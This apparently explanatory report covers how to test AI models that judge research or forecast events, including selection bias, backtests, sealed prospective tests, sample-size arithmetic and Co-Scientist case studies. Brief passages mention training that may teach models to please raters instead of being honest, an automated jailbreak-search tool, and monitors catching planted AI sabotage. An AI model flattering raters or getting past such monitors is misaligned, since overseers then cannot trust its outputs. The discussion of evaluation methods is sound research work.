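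CUSP also has a small set of questions about events that had not happened when the models answered, such as what the highest reported superconducting temperature will be at the end of 2027. Another question was when an AI system would score 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. One did in May 2026, earlier than all six models had predicted. The models also forecast that the best score with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, would rise from 64.7% in April 2026 to between 68% and 75% in October. Extending a benchmark's trend is much easier than picking a research project.

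### Choosing the best of many judges

A developer who tries many judges on the same past cases and keeps the best will overestimate its skill. Suppose 100 worthless judges each guess at random on 500 pairs of papers. The expected score of the best one is approximately

50% + m × 50% / √n

where n is the number of pairs and m is the expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard bell curve, about 2.51. With 500 pairs this gives 55.6%, or 278 right answers instead of 250. A single random guesser would do that well less than once in a hundred attempts, so the winner looks skilled. On new pairs it would fall back to 50%.

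| Pairs in the test | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| 500 | 53.4% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| 5,000 | 51.1% | 51.8% | 52.3% |

Four base models, five prompts and five saved stages of training already make 100 judges to choose from. Versions of the same model make similar mistakes, so these judges give fewer than 100 independent chances of a high score by luck. But the pairs are not independent either. A judge that favors neural networks would get many pairs from the 2010s right for that one reason. If each judge got the pairs right or wrong in blocks of ten, 500 pairs would be only as informative as 50 independent ones, and the best of 100 judges with no skill would score about 68%.

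Selection of this kind matters most for small test sets and for differences of a few points between methods. It can't produce a result like Scientific Judge's 82.7% on 1,000 pairs. The usual remedy is to choose the judge on one set of cases and report its score on another, preferably later, set that nobody has used before. The historical record contains a limited number of such cases. Once many groups have tuned their systems on the same public benchmark, the best published score has been selected from many attempts, even if each group was careful.

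### What happened to trading strategies

Investors have better evidence on this problem, because any strategy chosen on old prices can soon be tested on new ones. In 2016 Thomas Wiecki and three colleagues at Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote trading programs, compared the performance of 888 strategies in backtests with their performance on at least six months of later market data. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment by how much its returns fluctuate. The backtested ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later one. The more often a strategy's author had backtested it, the more its performance fell on the later data.

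Wiecki's team could still explain 17% of the variation in later performance by combining many features of each backtest, including how volatile the strategy was. The headline score was a poor summary of the backtest, perhaps because authors had been trying to raise it.

Professionals had similar trouble. In 2017 Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez examined 215 strategies that investment banks had marketed to clients. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73% lower in live use than in its backtest, and the drop was larger for complex strategies than for simple ones.

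These figures can't be applied directly to research. A six-month test is so short that chance alone can easily move an annual Sharpe ratio by 1.4, more than the usual gap between a good strategy and a worthless one. Markets also change in response to successful strategies. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published ways of predicting share returns and found that profits were 26% lower after the period of the original data and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting and attribute the further decline to investors who read the papers and traded on them.

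If funders follow the recommendations of a popular model trained to judge research, more people will work on the topics it rates highly and cite each other's papers. This could make the model's citation forecasts come true even if the topics were poor choices.

Developers of AI trading systems still often leave out basic precautions, or at least don't report them. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of such systems and found that only 50 reported splitting their data in order of time and 48 reported controls for survivorship bias. Good forecasts may also fail to produce good decisions. Xu and colleagues say the M6 forecasting competition highlighted this distinction in investing. In research, a judge may correctly predict that a paper will be famous without knowing whether a particular laboratory should have attempted the work.

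### Forecasters tested on later events

Models trained to forecast world events are the best case for transfer, because thousands of questions resolve within weeks. *AlphaBet*, from Georgia Tech and Amazon, trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model released in July 2025, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. It chose the final version of the model using a separate set of events that closed in January and February, and tested it on 230 events from March to May 2026.

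Training lowered the model's Brier score on the later events from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all possible answers, since many questions had more than two, and spreading the probability evenly would have scored 0.771. On FutureX, a separate set of questions from the same months, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. The market's forecasts remained better. On a geometric average, training raised the probability the model gave the true outcome from about half of the market's to about two thirds.

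The researchers then separated what the model had learned about searching from what it had learned about forecasting. Giving other models the articles the trained model had chosen improved their scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better, and it still scored 0.035 better with no articles. Much of the gain may therefore come from knowing how this kind of question usually turns out. The FutureX result suggests that some of this knowledge applies beyond one market, but it might not help with a new kind of question.

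The way a model is trained also affects what carries over. *AlphaBet* trained the same base model with the method from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, which supplies a fixed set of articles. When the resulting model had to search for itself, it made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score was worse than the untrained model's on the Polymarket questions (0.765) but better on FutureX (0.583). Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as the standard GRPO formula does, also made the model overconfident on later events, while leaving its accuracy about the same.

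Other results are less encouraging. The forecaster trained by Afifi and colleagues, for example, finished slightly behind a rule of always answering 50%.

Only a few months separated the training events from the test events in *AlphaBet*, but a research judge has to learn from much older papers. If papers are labeled five years after publication, a judge choosing projects in December 2026 can have learned only from those published by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. What a field rewards can change in less than five years, which may be why the management judge trained by Gong and colleagues did worse with older training articles.

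### Lasting signs of good work, or departures from the pattern

Those who expect research judgment to transfer think good work has recognisable features that outlast any topic, such as a method that applies to many problems or gives other researchers something to build on. Scientific Judge's reasoning that algorithms stay useful longer than data relies on such a feature. The model's accuracy on papers from 2025 is the best evidence for this view, though those papers appeared right after the ones it was trained on. But the features that Mule and colleagues' model learned from language research were of little use in other areas of AI.

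The opposing view is that the most valuable work departs from the pattern of past work, so a judge trained on that pattern will reject it. For example, GPT-5.4 drew two sensible but wrong inferences from the earlier literature on the opioid receptor. It chose drugs that activate the receptor only weakly, because the published evidence favored them, and it considered the real finding too new and too narrow to expect.

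Some benchmarks can't settle this disagreement because they leave out developments that departed from the earlier record. Tian and colleagues based their 500 questions about AI research only on developments that a reader could have inferred from that record. This avoids rewarding lucky guesses, but a model could answer every question correctly without anticipating a surprise. Even on these questions, AI research agents matched later developments only modestly better than plain language models. The agents often cited the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion about where the field would go.

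Other tests reward a model for predicting that a field will carry on as before. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had models read recent papers on one of 52 machine-learning topics and write five research ideas. An idea counted as correct if a paper from roughly the next three months matched it. When working from a short summary of the literature, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had at least one match in 94.9% of cases, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4.1. Qwen's ideas were broader and so easier to match, but Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the difference this explains. They also say that a match doesn't show that the idea was valuable.

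Both views can be right about different projects, and which matters more in practice depends on how much of the total value comes from unusual ones. Suppose a funder can support 100 of 1,000 proposals. 990 are familiar, and 198 of them would succeed, for a value of 1 each. The other ten are unusual, and only one would succeed, for a value of 100. Choosing at random yields an average of 29.8, with 19.8 from the familiar proposals and 10 from the unusual ones. A judge that selects only familiar proposals, but doubles the success rate to 40%, yields 40. If the unusual success were worth 300 instead, random choice would yield 49.8, more than the judge. The two methods are equal when the unusual success is worth 202, slightly more than the 198 familiar successes combined.

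Average accuracy on pairs would barely reflect this failure, since it concerns one proposal in a thousand. To detect it, a tester would have to add up the value of the proposals the judge selected. The funder in the example could also reserve ten places for the unusual proposals, giving up four familiar successes but guaranteeing the large one. Recognizing that a proposal is unusual is much easier than recognizing that it is right, but a real funder would receive far more than ten unusual proposals, most of them bad.

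Relying on one judge could also make unusual proposals rarer. A language model wrote all the papers in Ai2's simulated year of AI research, and the results were less diverse than real research.

### Alignment research

Much of the experimental work in alignment research is less than ten years old, so a trainer can't obtain ten-year labels for most of it, and five-year labels cover only its early part. A test would need about 200 independent pairs to reliably distinguish a judge with 60% accuracy from one that guesses, but the expert-labelled set that Baig and colleagues built from AI safety proposals had 92 pairs after filtering.

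Researchers also disagree about which alignment work succeeded. A 2017 paper showed how to train a system from people's comparisons of its behaviour, and the method later helped turn language models into chat assistants. Some researchers consider the method a major advance because people can use it to teach a model goals that they can't write down as rules. Others think it mainly made models more useful as products, and may teach them to please their raters instead of being honest. The paper's very high citation count doesn't resolve this dispute. A panel of experts would also have trouble resolving it, since the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study hardly agreed with one another before discussion.

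The benchmark by Li and colleagues includes safety research on language models. In one example, with a cutoff of October 2024, a model predicted an automated search for conversations that get a chatbot to break its safety rules. The prediction matched a system called GOAT, whose paper appeared that same month, so its developers had probably finished most of the work before the cutoff. The forecast correctly described what people were already doing, but the match doesn't show whether such tools make AI systems safer.

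Many alignment researchers care most about whether their methods will work on systems far more capable than today's. No historical cutoff provides that outcome, even with a complete archive. A trainer could use fields with more settled outcomes and hope that the judgment transfers, but Scientific Judge gained much less in physics when it trained only on computer science. A trainer could instead use alignment problems with a measurable result, such as how often a monitor catches sabotage that the experimenters planted. These problems provide labels within days, but they favour research on dangers that people already know how to measure.

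## Testing predictions before the outcome is known

In a prospective test, judges record their predictions before anyone knows the outcome. A tester could take pairs of papers posted this week and ask a model which paper in each pair will have more citations in December 2031. The answer can't be in the model's training data or on today's web, so the model can search freely. The tester doesn't need to reconstruct the scientific record as it stood at a past date, and can't pick a paper because it later became famous.

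A prospective test that uses the same label as a backtest keeps that label's flaws. If citation counts favour fashionable topics in a backtest, they will do so in 2031 too, and five years will still be too short to judge papers that are recognised late. Prospective tests also tend to be small, because outcomes take years to arrive. Some are less prospective than they look, because the early citations of papers that have been out for six months may already show which one is ahead.

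### Designing the test

The tester starts by freezing the model and its tools. This means saving a copy if the model's weights are public. If a company runs the model, the tester has to record the exact version, prompts, settings and search tools, and collect all the answers at once, since the company may change or withdraw the model. A tester can also fix the procedure before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a pilot on 14 models, after which the researchers registered their full protocol on 25 March 2026, including a rule for which future models would qualify. They ran it on six models released later, so they could not have adjusted the protocol to suit those models.

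Testers should choose questions by a rule fixed before any predictions are made. Otherwise, they could drop questions on which the model looks weak. The rule could be a published program that takes every AI paper posted in the first week of January and pairs papers at random within each subfield, keeping the close cases. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a benchmark on predicting how language model training will turn out, froze three test sets of 150 training runs each before evaluating any model. It fixed the selection rule for a further 232 runs in advance.

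Next, the tester seals and dates the predictions. A simple way is to publish a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one prediction would change the hash, so anyone can later recalculate it to check that the file is the original. The tester should also specify in the file the label and the grading date, such as citations in OpenAlex on 1 January 2032, and how ties and withdrawn papers will be handled. Otherwise the tester could try several indexes and years and report the combination with the best score.

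*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecast how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave with real users. The researchers registered their predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and revised them on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found a programming error in some of the estimates. They reported the original, revised and corrected results, so readers can see how much each change helped.

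The tester should also have people answer the same questions, and apply simple rules to them, such as choosing the paper whose topic grew faster last year or whose authors have more citations. A model that scores 65% has shown little judgment if one of these rules scores 66%. Finally, the tester should publish every result, including those of judges that did badly, because a developer who seals predictions from twenty judges and reports only the best has the same selection problem as in a backtest. Li and colleagues propose a sealed test of this kind for their benchmark on what researchers will study next, but have not run it. They note that slow publication, gaps in the collection of papers and grading errors would still be problems.

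### How many pairs are enough

Suppose a judge's true accuracy is p, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting that it is better than guessing, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of independent pairs needed is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a judge with 60% accuracy, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39 and the denominator is 0.1, so n is about 194. For 55% accuracy, the denominator is half as large and n rises to about 780.

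Showing that a judge beats a simple rule takes more pairs than showing that it beats random guessing. If the judge and the rule disagree on 40% of pairs and the judge is five percentage points more accurate overall, the tester needs about 1,250 pairs to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but papers from one trend, such as AI agents, tend to succeed or fail together. With m pairs per trend and a correlation of ρ between results within a trend, n pairs are worth only

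n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 200 pairs from 20 trends, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.3. They are worth 200/3.7, or about 54. To get the equivalent of 194, the tester would need about 720 pairs from 72 trends. Reusing papers doesn't help much either. Twenty papers can form 190 different pairs, but they still provide only twenty citation counts.

### What live tests have found

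Forecasters of world events have far more experience with live tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench regularly asks models about events that haven't happened yet. Each round has 250 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and 250 that a program generates from data such as share prices. The institute compares the models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. In its October 2025 report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

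The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to a baseline built on 2024 predictions and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they usually do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

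ForecastBench also shows why simple baselines matter. On market questions, forecasters can see a recent market price, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. On the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, copying the price scores 70.9. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, both worse than copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that were significantly better, although the superforecasters and the top AI system came close. In a test of research judgment, a judge that sees early citations or the authors' records should likewise have to beat a simple rule that uses only that information.

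Metaculus collects new human forecasts every season, so bots aren't compared with a frozen human baseline. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Some researchers had already used backtests to argue that language models could beat superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on those claims, partly because many of the papers report leakage. The live results from 2025 support that doubt.

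AI research may be especially hard to forecast. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one within months. A good score on forecasting elections and share prices is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge AI research.

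Other live tests ask people to predict scientific results. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on prediction markets in which researchers bet on whether repeat experiments would confirm published psychology findings. The markets correctly predicted 29 of 41 outcomes. Since 2020 the Social Science Prediction Platform has collected forecasts of studies whose results are not yet out. Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt found that across its first 100 projects the average forecast was informative, but forecasters tended to overestimate effect sizes.

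*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested language models on a similar task. The models read plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and predicted the size of the effects. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers released after its training cutoff. With effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome, its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero.

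This was a backtest in a clean window, since the results were already public. The models wrote the questions from registered plans without seeing the papers, which kept hindsight out of the wording. But only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions written by Vivalt's team of models passed the matching and screening steps, so researchers' decisions about what to report in their papers affected which questions remained. The effective sample is also smaller than 1,459, since a surprising result in one paper can affect the answers to several questions.

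Predicting a result is different from judging whether a study is worth running, but the two are connected because a study whose result everyone can predict is seldom worth much. Most of the models gave realistic ranges for their forecasts, and results were harder to predict when the range was wide. Vivalt suggests concentrating research where the forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a policy.

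*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) came closer to a live test of AI research. GPT-5 read descriptions of experiments in 52 papers newly posted on arXiv and predicted 79 benchmark results before search engines had indexed the papers. Its predictions correlated with the results at 0.78 and were off by 14.1 points on average. GPT-5 also predicted an average error of 16.0 for the study's own main test, and the actual figure was 14.7. However, the papers were already online, and the researchers who wrote them knew the results.

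Nobody seems to have published a large prospective test in which a model chose between research projects and testers waited to see which proved worth the effort. *Proof of Time* includes next-year forecasts, but only of benchmark scores.

### Unpublished results as a substitute for waiting

A laboratory with finished but unpublished work can test a model without waiting for new results. The best-known case involves Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several copies of a language model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs spread between species of bacteria. A cf-PICI builds the protein shell of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, but not the tail a phage needs to enter a cell. The team had found that cf-PICIs take tails from different phages, which lets them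 enter new hosts.

Penadés and his colleagues asked Co-Scientist a question whose answer they had found but not yet made public. Two days later, the system returned five explanations, with the team's own at the top, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team used an unpublished result because validating a new hypothesis can take decades. It adds that some of the other four explanations opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

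The main objection is that earlier papers held part of the answer. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the researchers gave the system their question, an introduction and a list of references. The list included their own 2023 paper, which reported that the elements steal phage tails. The team then thought the elements could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell. It took the researchers years to see that the elements could also pick up tails outside the cell, perhaps because they had assumed a limit that the system did not apply. Co-Scientist therefore combined published findings in a useful way. Maria Liakata, a specialist in language processing at Queen Mary University of London, calls the study "more of a showcase paper".

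The case has other limits as a test of research judgment. The researchers chose the question and already knew that it had an interesting answer, so the system did not have to decide whether the problem was worth years of work. It is also a single case, so readers can't tell how often similar trials fail. The 33 comparisons that Wen and colleagues made with unpublished ideas are less striking but more informative, because they include the misses. Some journals already accept studies based on their plans, before researchers collect data, and these studies could provide a much larger set of comparisons. A model could make sealed predictions about all of them, and the journals would publish the results whether or not they were exciting.

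A smaller case from the same project did involve choosing before the outcome was known. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covers only five drugs. If two of the five work and the drugs were divided at random, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

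In another experiment, reported in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), cancer specialists chose which drugs to test from the system's 30 top-ranked candidates for a type of leukaemia. That is a sensible way to find drugs, but it doesn't separate the system's judgment from the specialists'. A cleaner test would draw some drugs at random from the system's list and some from the specialists' own, and run the same experiments on both.

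### Using early outcomes

A prospective test with a five-year label that begins in December 2026 will end in December 2031, when nobody will still be using today's models. The result could still show whether a training method works if developers are using the same method on newer models, but most developers will want an answer sooner.

Researchers can grade predictions against an early outcome that stands in for the later one. Ajith and colleagues, for example, use citations in the first year. But an early measure can improve while the outcome that matters gets worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths. A large trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

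Old papers show how good a stand-in is. Suppose that in past pairs from the same field, the leader after one year was still ahead after five years 80% of the time. A judge that is right about the five-year winner in 70% of pairs should then be right about the one-year winner in

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

or 62%. The first term covers pairs where the judge is right and the leader stays the same, and the second covers pairs where it is wrong about year five but the lead changes hands. Working backwards, a score of 62% on the early label suggests 70% on the late one.

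The early label makes the test faster but requires more pairs. A judge with 60% accuracy on the five-year label would score only 56% on the one-year label, so the tester would need about 540 independent pairs instead of 194. This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to which papers start slowly. A judge that favors papers similar to paper A, which led for four years before paper B overtook it, will do better on the early label than on the late one. Testers can check for this in old data by seeing whether the judge's accuracy falls on pairs where the lead changed.

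A short live test can also check a long backtest. Suppose a model scores 72% in a backtest with one-year labels and 70% with five-year labels. The tester then runs a one-year live test with the same frozen model and selection rule. If the live score is close to 72%, leakage and hindsight probably did little to raise the one-year backtest score, which makes the five-year score more believable. If the live score is 58%, neither backtest score is very trustworthy. With 200 independent pairs, the margin of error is about six points, so the test would detect a drop to 58% but could easily miss a drop to 68%.

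Some of a drop in performance on live predictions may have causes other than leakage, such as the model's knowledge going out of date, and a clean control model can help separate these from leakage. A good live result doesn't completely rule out leakage in the five-year backtest either, because a model may have memorized which papers became classics far better than which ones led after twelve months.

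### When predictions change the outcome

A sealed prediction can't influence anyone, but a funder that uses a judge acts on its advice. Xu and colleagues list feedback between forecasts and the events they predict as an unsolved problem for forecasting systems. A popular judge can make its own citation forecasts come true. If a project it rejects never produces a paper, nobody finds out whether the judge was wrong. After a few years, the funder's records would show that highly scored projects did well, even if the scores were random.

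Random allocation solves much of this problem. A funder could set aside part of its budget, have the judge score every proposal eligible for it, seal the scores, and choose the winners by lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand already uses a lottery to choose among eligible applications for its Explorer Grants. Since the scores don't affect who gets the money, a difference in success between high-scoring and low-scoring projects would be evidence of judgment. If 36% of high-scoring projects and 18% of low-scoring ones succeed, the funder would need about 95 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which could take a small programme many years.

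The lottery also provides outcomes for projects that the judge would have turned down. No historical record contains these outcomes, and developers could use them to train the next judge. However, the funder also supports some projects that a good judge would have rejected, so it makes sense to limit the lottery to proposals that reviewers consider sound.

A second lottery can measure how much publicising a prediction changes the outcome. A website could score new papers and show the scores for a random half. If high-scoring papers average 12 citations when readers see the score and 10 when they don't, displaying the score probably added about two citations. The effect on the whole field may be smaller, because some of those citations might otherwise have gone to papers whose scores stayed hidden. To find out, the website would have to randomise whole subfields, showing all the scores in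 some and none in others.
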